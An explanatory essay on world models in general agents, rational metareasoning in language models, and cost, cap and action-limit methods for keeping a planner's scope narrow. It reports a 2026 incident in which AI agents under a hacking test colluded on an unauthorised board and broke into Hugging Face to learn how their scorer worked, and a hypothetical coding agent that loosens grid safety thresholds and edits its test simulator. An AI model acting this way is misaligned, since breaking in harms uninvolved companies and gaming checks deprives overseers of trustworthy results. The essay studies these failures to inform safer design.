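*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also holds that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. But an agent that must handle many different tasks has a very broad purpose. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask how much such an agent has to know.

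The setting is a world with a finite number of situations, in which the agent always sees which situation it is in. The probabilities never change, every situation is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. A world model is an estimate of the probability p that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, for every combination of s, a and s′.

A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. They call δ the failure rate. They also assume that the agent always makes the same choice given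 the same goal and history.

Their theorem is that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then recover every probability p with an error of at most

√(2 · p · (1 − p) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)))

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a door opens 30 percent of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot must push it 50 times, and its first action commits it to betting that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" when k is 14 or less and on "at most k" when k is 15 or more. An observer who sees only these choices can divide 15 by 50 to estimate the probability as 0.3. If the robot succeeds only half as often as a perfect agent in the worst case, it may switch anywhere from 14 to 16, so the estimate is still between 0.28 and 0.32.

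The general guarantee is looser than this, but it tightens as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. The largest possible errors for an event with a probability of 0.5 are as follows.

| Goal depth | No failures | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | no useful limit |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it achieves that success rate on goals with a thousand steps, it must still contain a fairly accurate model.

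Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.01, even an agent that never falls short at depth 101 could be off by 0.014, so it could treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the event's probability takes a depth of about 200 when that probability is 0.5 and about 20,000 when it is 0.01. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or competence need only learn the more common transitions. The theorem also counts every failure equally, whatever the stakes, so an agent could meet its conditions and still ignore a rare but disastrous event.

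An experiment tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with more data could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell as goals got deeper, at about the rate in the formula.

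### Why the range of goals matters

A robot that only ever has to find the engineer could memorise a route and learn nothing about repairing machines. If it may also have to repair a machine, and must choose whichever task is more likely to succeed, it needs some idea of how well its repairs work. Under the inclusion rule, each additional goal adds a decision, and a fact that is worthless to one decision may be valuable to another.

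The goals also have to extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the immediate result of its next action, even though we can infer nothing about the probabilities from its choices.

The proof only requires an agent to be competent at n well-chosen goals. These goals are bets on the probability that the observer wants to recover, so it is not very surprising that an agent that wins them must know the odds. The more useful lesson is that competence at some simple tasks requires enough knowledge to plan for many others. An agent that learned the odds on the door from one set of goals could, in principle, use them for a new goal.

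The theorem also doesn't account for the resources that computation uses. It shows what an agent must know to succeed at a range of goals, but not whether success would be worth the effort of learning it. An agent that follows the inclusion rule might reasonably do badly at goals it expects to have only rarely.

Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. The agent also doesn't need to understand everything about the world. If a wet lawn and a running sprinkler always appear together, an agent can plan for new goals without knowing which causes the other. It may need to know which is the cause if the world itself changes, for example if someone turns the sprinkler off.

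### Knowing only part of the world

The theorem's strictest assumption is that the agent does reasonably well at every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that has no memory and never acts at random cannot maintain this guarantee as goals get deeper. To illustrate, if an agent does a step 99 percent as well as possible and a goal requires that step 100 times, the agent will succeed only about 37 percent as often as the best agent.

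Lu and colleagues point out that real tasks often depend on a few critical steps. For example, an agent shopping on a website has to log in, choose the right version of a product and submit the order. It can succeed with a completely wrong model of pages that it never needs. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. If the agent has a failure rate of δ, below 0.5, on goals designed to depend only on that transition, its implied estimate is off by at most

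1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · p · (1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With a depth of 50, a failure rate of 5 percent and an event with a probability of 0.5, the limit is 0.025, compared with 0.104 from the original theorem. But the certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to check whether an agent knows something the tester already knows, but not to learn anything new.

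In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the worst-case requirement on an agent's performance with an average one. An agent may fail badly at some goals and may choose at random, but if its average shortfall is small, its behaviour still determines an approximately correct model. Different families of tasks also require different kinds of knowledge. For example, if the world switches between several regimes, agents that do well have to keep track of the current one. Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test.

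*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't fully see which situation they are in. The proof works even if every situation looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real situations and the agent can succeed without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations.

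Cifuentes also notes that the best strategy in this proof is to make one informed choice and then move at random until the right situations come up. This works only because the agent loses nothing by taking longer. The result might not hold if delay were penalized, so it is unclear how much an agent under time pressure must know about what it can't see.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove the narrower result that an agent that can reliably carry out a set of intentions must have a model of the parts of the world those intentions involve. Richens is a co-author, so he seems to accept that the size of the model depends on the range of tasks.

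A partial model can be better than a full one. In one experiment, a program controlled a simulated robot arm that moved blocks on a table. Before the program planned, a language model picked out the actions that would work in the current situation. For example, "pick up the orange block" would work if the hand was beside the block but not if it was across the room. The program then predicted the results of only those actions. It had fewer possibilities to search and earned more reward than a program that predicted the results of every action.

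Even with a perfect model, a planner can fail badly if it leaves the wrong options out of its search. In another experiment, the program had to stack three blocks using a perfect simulator as its model, while the researchers varied how accurately it picked out workable actions. With a fixed amount of search, mistakes in picking out those actions led to what the researchers describe as catastrophic failures.

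### Training language models to ration their reasoning

Language models now do much of their reasoning by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and every word uses computing power. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to write these steps only when they help. For a question x with correct answer y, they gave a chain of reasoning z the reward

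log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − 0.1 · length(z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last term is a penalty for the length of the reasoning, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). Under this formula, ten more tokens are worth writing only if they make the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely. Long reasoning is therefore not worthwhile on a question the model would probably get right anyway.

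The training set contained 4,096 questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains of reasoning per question. The researchers kept the chains that scored above the average for their question and trained the model on them. They compared this method, called RaM, with STaR, an earlier method that keeps chains that lead to the right answer, however long they are.

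| Model | Method | Rescaled accuracy | Tokens of reasoning | How much shorter on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RaM | 50.1% | 171 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RaM | 63.5% | 146 | 36% |

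RaM used 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than STaR and was at least as accurate. De Sabbata and colleagues also asked whether the models had learned to adjust the length of their reasoning to a question's difficulty or simply to write less. They called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without any reasoning. The ready-made chat versions of the same models hardly adapted. The smaller one wrote 221 tokens on easy questions and 222 on hard ones.

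The evidence that RaM adapts the length of reasoning to a question's difficulty is good for the smaller model but not for the larger one. Compared with STaR, RaM cut the smaller model's reasoning by 44 percent on easy questions and 26 percent on hard ones. It cut the larger model's reasoning by 31 percent on both. The larger model had learned to write less, but it was no better than before at matching the amount of reasoning to what each question needed.

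RaM's responses were also 28 to 36 percent shorter than STaR's on unfamiliar questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 27.0 to 29.5 percent for the smaller model and fell from 40.2 to 36.4 percent for the larger. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap for both models, but only slightly for the larger one, so it may have lost some accuracy. The reasoning shortened least in subjects such as physics and engineering, which need several steps, and most on questions that tested recall.

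These are small models from 2024, and later systems control reasoning in other ways. De Sabbata and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) lets users set the length of its reasoning. They also cite Arora and Zanette (2025), who penalised length in training to shorten the mathematical reasoning of models that had been trained to write long chains of thought. Users who set the budget have to judge the value of computation, whereas a model trained with a length penalty makes that judgement itself, using habits it learned from the training questions.

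### Thinking longer and considering more

None of these experiments shows how many factors a model took into account. A shorter chain of reasoning might leave out a factor or cover the same factors in fewer words, and a longer one might only repeat the same two considerations. De Sabbata and colleagues also cite studies that question whether models use their written reasoning to reach their answers, so a factor could appear in the text without affecting the answer.

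More reasoning may not help much if a model starts with the wrong idea of the problem. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) discusses a finding by Luo and colleagues (2025) that language models often commit early to a poor line of reasoning and seldom recover. Poor starts reduced performance by nearly 20 percent. The students in Nairobi who thought for longer but hardly improved may have had the same problem.

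Oh and Gobet propose that a system should judge how difficult a problem is and choose a strategy before it starts to answer, then use the results to improve its later judgements. Their design draws on psychological theories of how people monitor their own thinking. They have not tested it, and they do not argue that it would be the best use of limited computation.

A better test of scope is to change one fact and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the host asks a language model where to hold her party and says the weather is dry and calm. If she changes "calm" to "very windy", the model should recommend moving the party indoors. If it still recommends the garden, wind isn't affecting its choice, even if it discusses wind at length. If it recommends moving indoors without mentioning wind, its model still included wind. A researcher could repeat this for many facts, and at several levels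 of stakes, to see which factors start to affect the answer as the stakes rise.

Questions and tool calls are better evidence of scope than length is, because each one concerns something specific. The value of information is also a standard for judging them. If a perfect forecast costs $5, an assistant planning the host's $1,000 party should buy it, since it is worth $258 to her. For a $10 party, the forecast is worth only $2.58, so the assistant should not buy it. An assistant that buys the forecast both times is probably following a habit. One that never buys it may be ignoring the weather or think its own guess is good enough.

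De Sabbata and colleagues did not test their models as agents, which they note would require including the cost of each tool call in the reward. The fee for a forecast is easy to include, but some tool calls also harm other people. An agent that searches a private database may use little computing power and still do a lot of harm. If the reward counts only tokens and fees, training will teach the agent to ignore that harm when deciding whether to search.

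### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

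This could be a case of valuable information widening a planner's scope. Suppose an agent thinks the scorer works in one of two equally likely ways, and its answer will pass 90 percent of the time if prepared for the right one and 10 percent if prepared for the wrong one. Finding out how the scorer works would raise its chance of passing from 50 to 90 percent. If the agent weighs that gain only against the computation it would use, it may well conclude that the scorer is worth investigating. Access to outside systems would also have given the agents an option they were not supposed to have, and such options can make new factors worth investigating.

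An agent could have thought about the scorer without breaking in, however, by including it in its model, guessing how it worked and carrying on with the test. Breaking in was a separate decision about how to observe the scorer, and it harmed a company that had no part in the test. If an agent had treated that harm as equivalent to losing even one pass, the break-in would have failed the inclusion rule, because the information was worth only 0.4 of a pass. The agents may therefore have been right that the information was useful but badly underestimated the harm of getting it. Or they may have predicted the harm correctly and given it no weight, in which case the fault was in their goals rather than their estimates.

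METR's finding about the agents' motive also fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation. If the agents had wanted only to pass, stealing the answers would seem more useful than stealing information about how the scorer worked. Perhaps they expected to use what they learned on many later problems, or perhaps training had made them avoid the more obvious form of cheating. METR had to infer the motive from the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and the reasons a language model writes down may not be what caused it to act.

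Habit is another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that tends to raise the score. If investigating scorers often raised the score in training, agents might keep doing it where it has little value, without considering whether it is worthwhile in the current case. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into computer systems was close to what they were supposed to do.

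The number of agents involved is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were in contact with one another. If a few proposed the attack and the others followed, the 700 participants did not each judge independently that the information was worth having.

Researchers could test these explanations in a sealed copy of the test, with no connection to real companies. If they told the agents exactly how the scorer worked, investigating the scorer would have no value, so agents that still investigated it would probably be acting from habit. If they raised the penalty for leaving the test area and the agents left less often, the agents would be taking at least that penalty into account. If they removed the message board and far fewer agents joined in, that would suggest most of the 700 had been following the others.

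## Using costs and incentives to keep a planner's scope narrow

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have taken their test without modelling the scorer. A designer who wants a planner to leave out such a factor can try to make the factor fail the inclusion rule, S · v(f) > c(f). Penalizing computation more heavily increases c(f), and capping computation limits how many factors the planner can model. The designer can also reduce v(f) by capping the value of extra performance, removing actions, or arranging the task so that the factor can't change the best action.

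These measures depend on the planner responding to value and cost. A planner that investigates scorers out of habit won't stop just because the information has become worthless.

### Raising the price of computation

Suppose each refinement costs the host $30 instead of $5. For a $1,000 party, only learning the weather exactly, worth $258, is still worthwhile. For a $10,000 wedding, better estimates of the chance of rain ($227) and of her preferences ($44) are also worthwhile, each considered alone. A given price therefore keeps the model narrow only up to certain stakes, so the designer has to set it for the largest decision the planner will face.

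A price also removes the factors with the lowest value relative to their cost first, and these may not be the ones that worry the designer. Suppose the host gets her perfect forecast by listening in on someone's private telephone line. A general price has to exceed $258 to stop her, and a price that high also removes every other refinement. A $300 charge on that forecast alone would stop her from using it and leave the other refinements in place. But she could then call the 80 percent forecaster, whose advice is worth $153, so she would still model the weather using a different source.

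A cap on total computation limits a planner's scope more reliably as stakes rise, because the best set of factors to model within a fixed budget stays the same when all the stakes rise in proportion. A designer can therefore check the cap by doubling all the stakes. If the planner then models different factors, it may be using computation that the cap doesn't cover, such as work it hands to another program. The cap becomes less restrictive as the planner gets more efficient, because the planner can model more factors within the same budget.

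*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such limits constrain only the quantity they apply to. A limit on prompt edits, for example, restricts how much the text changes, but someone still has to test how much the system's behaviour changes. A cap on tokens has the same weakness, since a language model can introduce a new factor in three words.

Designers can also put a price on departing from ordinary behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that chooses a probability distribution P over plans to maximize

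λ · E[score] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here P₀ is a default distribution over plans, chosen without knowledge of the environment, and KL is a standard measure of how far P departs from it. The optimization pressure, λ, works like the stakes divided by the penalty per unit of KL. The solution gives each plan a probability proportional to its default probability times e^(λ · score).

Suppose one in a million of an agent's default plans cheats the scorer and scores 1, while all the others score 0. The agent then cheats about 0.015 percent of the time with λ at 5, 2.2 percent with λ at 10, and 77 percent with λ at 15. A designer who tested the agent only at 5 would have little warning of the higher rates.

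Marklund and his co-authors prove that some amount of pressure, with a suitable score, lets an agent do better than the default even if the score contains very little information about what the designer wants. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof doesn't tell the designer how to find the right pressure. Waiting for the score to level off isn't safe, because *Optimizing the Score* warns that true performance may start falling while the score is still rising. The designer needs separate evidence of quality that the planner isn't optimizing.

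### Capping what success is worth

A designer can also reduce what the planner gains by doing better, without changing the cost of modelling. Suppose any party that scores at least 0.57 counts as a full success and anything lower as a failure. The indoor party scores 0.67 in rain and 0.57 in sun, so it always succeeds. Neither the forecast nor anything else the host might model then has any value.

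Now suppose the goal is to maximize the probability of scoring above 0.6. The host reaches that score indoors only if it rains and outdoors only if it is sunny. Without a forecast, she goes outdoors and succeeds 60 percent of the time. With a perfect forecast she always succeeds, so the forecast is worth 0.4, which is more than it was worth without a cap.

A gentler cap counts scores normally up to a level c and ignores any excess. If c is between 0.57 and 1, a perfect forecast is worth 0.6 · (c − 0.57).

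| Goal | Best choice without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Indoors | 0.258 |
| Original scores, capped at 0.6 | Indoors | 0.018 |
| Pass or fail, must score at least 0.57 | Indoors | 0 |
| Pass or fail, must score above 0.6 | Outdoors | 0.4 |

Even the pass mark of 0.57 is fragile, because an indoor party in the sun scores just enough to pass. In Poh and Horvitz's example, the host thinks more reflection could put that score anywhere from 0.52 to 0.62, so there is an even chance that the party fails. Staying indoors then succeeds only 70 percent of the time, and a perfect forecast is worth 0.3. Lowering the pass mark to 0.52 makes the forecast worthless again, so the designer should leave a margin for errors in the scores.

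Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI system that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car gains it nothing, but it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it might use enormous resources to make sure of the first car. Whether it should do so depends on what the resources cost and how much success is worth. If success is worth $1,000, the improvement is worth 90 cents, so a $5 refinement isn't worthwhile. If success is worth $1 million, the improvement is worth $900, so the same refinement is worthwhile. A capped goal therefore works much better when resources also have a price.

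The system could instead accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This lets it stop early but, as Arbital notes, doesn't rule out extreme plans, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies. The system might even replace itself with one that maximizes, because that would meet the threshold too.

A threshold that is hard to reach can also widen the planner's model. If the host insists on a 95 percent chance of scoring above 0.6, she has to consult six independent forecasters who are each right 80 percent of the time. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a learning program that stops exploring as soon as it finds an action that exceeds its aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that its exploration doesn't settle when the level is too high. The program values each action at

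(share of past trials) · (average result − aspiration level)

When an action beats the aspiration level, repeating it raises its value, so the program keeps choosing it. If every action falls short, repeating one lowers its value until the program switches to another. If the host's aspiration level is 0.7, and her indoor parties average 0.61 and her outdoor parties 0.60, she will keep switching forever and hold about 53 percent of her parties indoors. So if a planner is still experimenting after many similar tasks, its target may be out of reach.

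Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks the plans that ordinary behaviour could produce and chooses at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1 percent, instead of always taking the best. With that cutoff, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour, so a break-in that would ordinarily happen once in a million tries happens at most once in 10,000. But the quantilizer may still use a very wide model to rank the plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be cost-effective, because they weaken all of a system's planning, including the useful part.

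A designer can cap one part of a goal without capping the rest. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes a method that keeps a language model's safety score above a threshold instead of maximizing it, because maximizing it could make the answers overcautious and the reasoning worse. This limits the effort that goes into safety, but not what the model considers when it solves the task.

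*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) caps the task reward and ranks it alongside goals for deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth and having little impact on the world. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, success at the task can't make up for failure at a higher-ranked goal. The cap limits how much task reward a wider model could add, but the low-impact goal gives the planner a new reason to widen its model. For example, a party host who has to avoid disturbing anybody must consider the neighbours' sleep, which she could ignore if she cared only about the party.

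### Taking away actions

If the host may use only the living room, the weather can't affect where she holds the party, so a forecast is worth nothing, however high the stakes. Taking away an action changes v(f) because the planner then has fewer actions to compare.

Removing the wrong option can widen the model, as removing the hall would. The designer can avoid this by removing only options the planner wouldn't choose on its current beliefs, since removing those can't raise the value of anything it might learn. The host would currently choose indoors, so banning the garden is safe in this respect.

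The main difficulty is that planners often have more actions than their designers realise. Permission to run a command or send a message allows a huge range of actions. Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility company that asks a coding agent to maintain and improve the software for an energy grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. To keep passing the tests, it then changes the simulator, which the company has given it access to edit.

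Denying the agent write access to the simulator would rule out that plan, and *Optimizing the Score* notes that hard limits can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty. However, Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures for a designer to list and exclude in advance. Their main theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another, so it may overstate the difficulty of the designer's job. They get a similar result when groups of outcomes share a value, and leave more realistic kinds of generalization for later work.

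Attempts to take blocked actions are an obvious sign of failure, and effort spent on facts that matter only to those actions is a less obvious one. If the host keeps paying for forecasts after someone has banned the garden, she may be planning to get around the ban or acting from habit.

### Making a factor irrelevant

The most durable way to keep a planner from modeling a factor, when it works, is to arrange the task so that the same action is best whatever the factor turns out to be. Information about the factor then has exactly zero value, so neither higher stakes nor faster computers give the planner a reason to model it.

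One way to keep a planner's scope narrow is to offer it an option that is best in every case. The hall that scored 0.9 in any weather reduced the value of a forecast to 0.06, and a hall that scored 1 would reduce it to zero. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes that developers satisfy an AI system's unintended preferences when this takes little, so that the system has no need to get round their control. A well-fed person has little reason to work out how to steal food. The approach fails if a preference has no limit or if the developers are wrong about what the system's preferences are.

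Another way is to cut every path from the factor to the score, which the designer can check on a causal diagram. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), recommend more work on AI systems that don't model people. They imagine an AI system that plans a city's mass transit. Its designers test it on made-up cities, and the results look good. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may have found plans that only look good, and the designers can't easily tell because they are using the judgement it learned to satisfy. Similarly, when a student prepares for a test by studying past tests, her score becomes a worse measure of how well she knows the subject. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with a good model of people could more easily manipulate them if something went wrong.

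Suppose two transit designs are equally good, and the reviewers are equally likely to prefer either one. They approve their preferred design 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent of the time. Knowing their taste raises the planner's chance of approval from 75 to 90 percent, so it is worth 0.15 of an approval. If a traffic simulator that the reviewers can't influence scores the designs instead, knowing their taste is worth nothing.

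But the passengers are people too, and a system that can't predict when and where they travel won't design good transit. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it is hard to get useful work from a system with no model of people, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many tasks. The system's designer could try to let it model passengers but not reviewers, though much of what it learned about one group would probably apply to the other.

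If reviewers reject designs and rebuild the system until it produces one they like, they will tend to select versions that happen to please them, even if none of those versions models the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure from a system that optimizes for approval.

One suggestion is that an AI system trained in virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so by the time a designer gives them a task, they have already learned most of what they need to model people. Even a small benefit could then be enough for them to use that knowledge.

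*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses another way to make factors irrelevant, which is to train a system on an overseer's approval of its steps and never on results beyond a time limit. A trick that works only after that limit then brings no reward in training, which removes a reason to model the distant future. The paper cites work in which this kept language-model agents from learning some forms of multi-step cheating. But the overseer's approval now determines the reward, so knowing what the overseer likes becomes more valuable, and this gives the system an added reason to model people.

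A designer can check whether a factor still affects the plan by changing it. If someone tells a transit-planning system that its reviewers love trams, and it adds trams to a city that doesn't need them, it is still modeling the reviewers' taste.

### Services with fixed limits

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI systems as services rather than as a single agent with open-ended goals. This approach would apply several of these measures at once. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The limit on results caps the value of extra performance, and the limits on resources and time cap computation.

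A translation program that stops when it has translated the page has little use for a model of the stock market. Keeping scope narrow is harder when someone combines services. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's 2023 restatement, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, so each service could have a narrow model while the whole system takes thousands of factors into account. If the host uses one service for the forecast, another for the location and a third for the drinks, wind can affect her drinks order even though the drinks service doesn't model wind.

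A spending limit on each call to a service doesn't limit the whole system's spending unless someone also limits the number of calls. A program that can make a thousand $5 calls has a budget of $5,000. To find out how wide the whole system's scope is, the designer has to change a fact in one service's input and check whether the other services behave differently.

Some readers also doubt that a collection of services would replace agents. A commenter on the January 2026 post *How and why to read Drexler on AI* complained that Drexler hadn't explained how structured workflows could give AI systems superintelligent abilities without making them agents.

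### Cheap tasks and repeated tasks

For a single small task, putting a price on each added factor can keep the model narrow, even if no one knows which factors the planner has left out. Together, all the factors the host could add to her model are worth at most 0.39, or $3.90 for a $10 party. If each one costs $5, she shouldn't add any of them. This holds until the stakes reach about $13.

A designer can sometimes find a tighter limit. If a narrow model's score for every available plan is within ε of the correct score, the plan it scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score for the chosen plan can be ε too high and the score for the best plan ε too low. With an ε of 0.02, modelling everything else would gain the host at most 0.04, or $40 for a $1,000 party. The available plans must include ones that gather information, such as checking the forecast and then choosing.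 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) derives this bound and warns that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for plans the planner finds by optimizing.

Keeping a planner's scope narrow on routine tasks is harder than it looks, because repetition lowers the threshold for modelling any factor that stays useful from one task to the next. A factor that isn't worth modelling for one delivery may be worth modelling for a company that makes a million deliveries.

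In the forum exchange *What does it mean to ask “how hard should I optimize”?*, one commenter suggests that a planner treats mental effort as part of the problem and tries to minimize it. Another replies that people usually don't do that when their lives are at stake. Both could be right under the inclusion rule, because a person can dislike effort just as much in an emergency and still put in far more when more depends on the result.

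The designer also has a reason to widen the planner's scope. If removing a cap would make each wedding $100 better, a planning company loses $100 of value per wedding by keeping it, and a competitor may not have a cap. Marklund and colleagues describe finding ways to reduce risk without sacrificing capability as an important open problem. Costs therefore keep a planner narrow most reliably when the omitted factors would add little even if it could model them at no cost, since neither the planner nor the company would then gain much from a wider model.

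### What to measure

Someone who has to judge a claim that a planner is narrow should check at least the following.

1. **The value of omitted factors.** Give the planner the omitted factors for free, one at a time and then in groups, and see how much its results improve. If they improve a lot, only the cost is keeping those factors out.
2. **The price.** Add up what the planner pays to observe, represent and compute with each factor, including tool calls. Divide by the factor's value per unit of stakes, and compare the result with the largest stakes the planner will face.
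3. **The budget.** Keep the cap fixed and double all the stakes. If the planner starts to model different things, look for computation that the cap doesn't cover.
4. **The action set.** List everything the planner's permissions allow, whether or not anyone intends it to do those things. Record any attempts at blocked actions, and any effort spent on facts that matter only to them.
5. **Scope at several levels of stakes and computing power.** Change one fact at a time and record which changes alter the planner's actions. Repeat this with higher stakes and more computing power than the planner will have in use.
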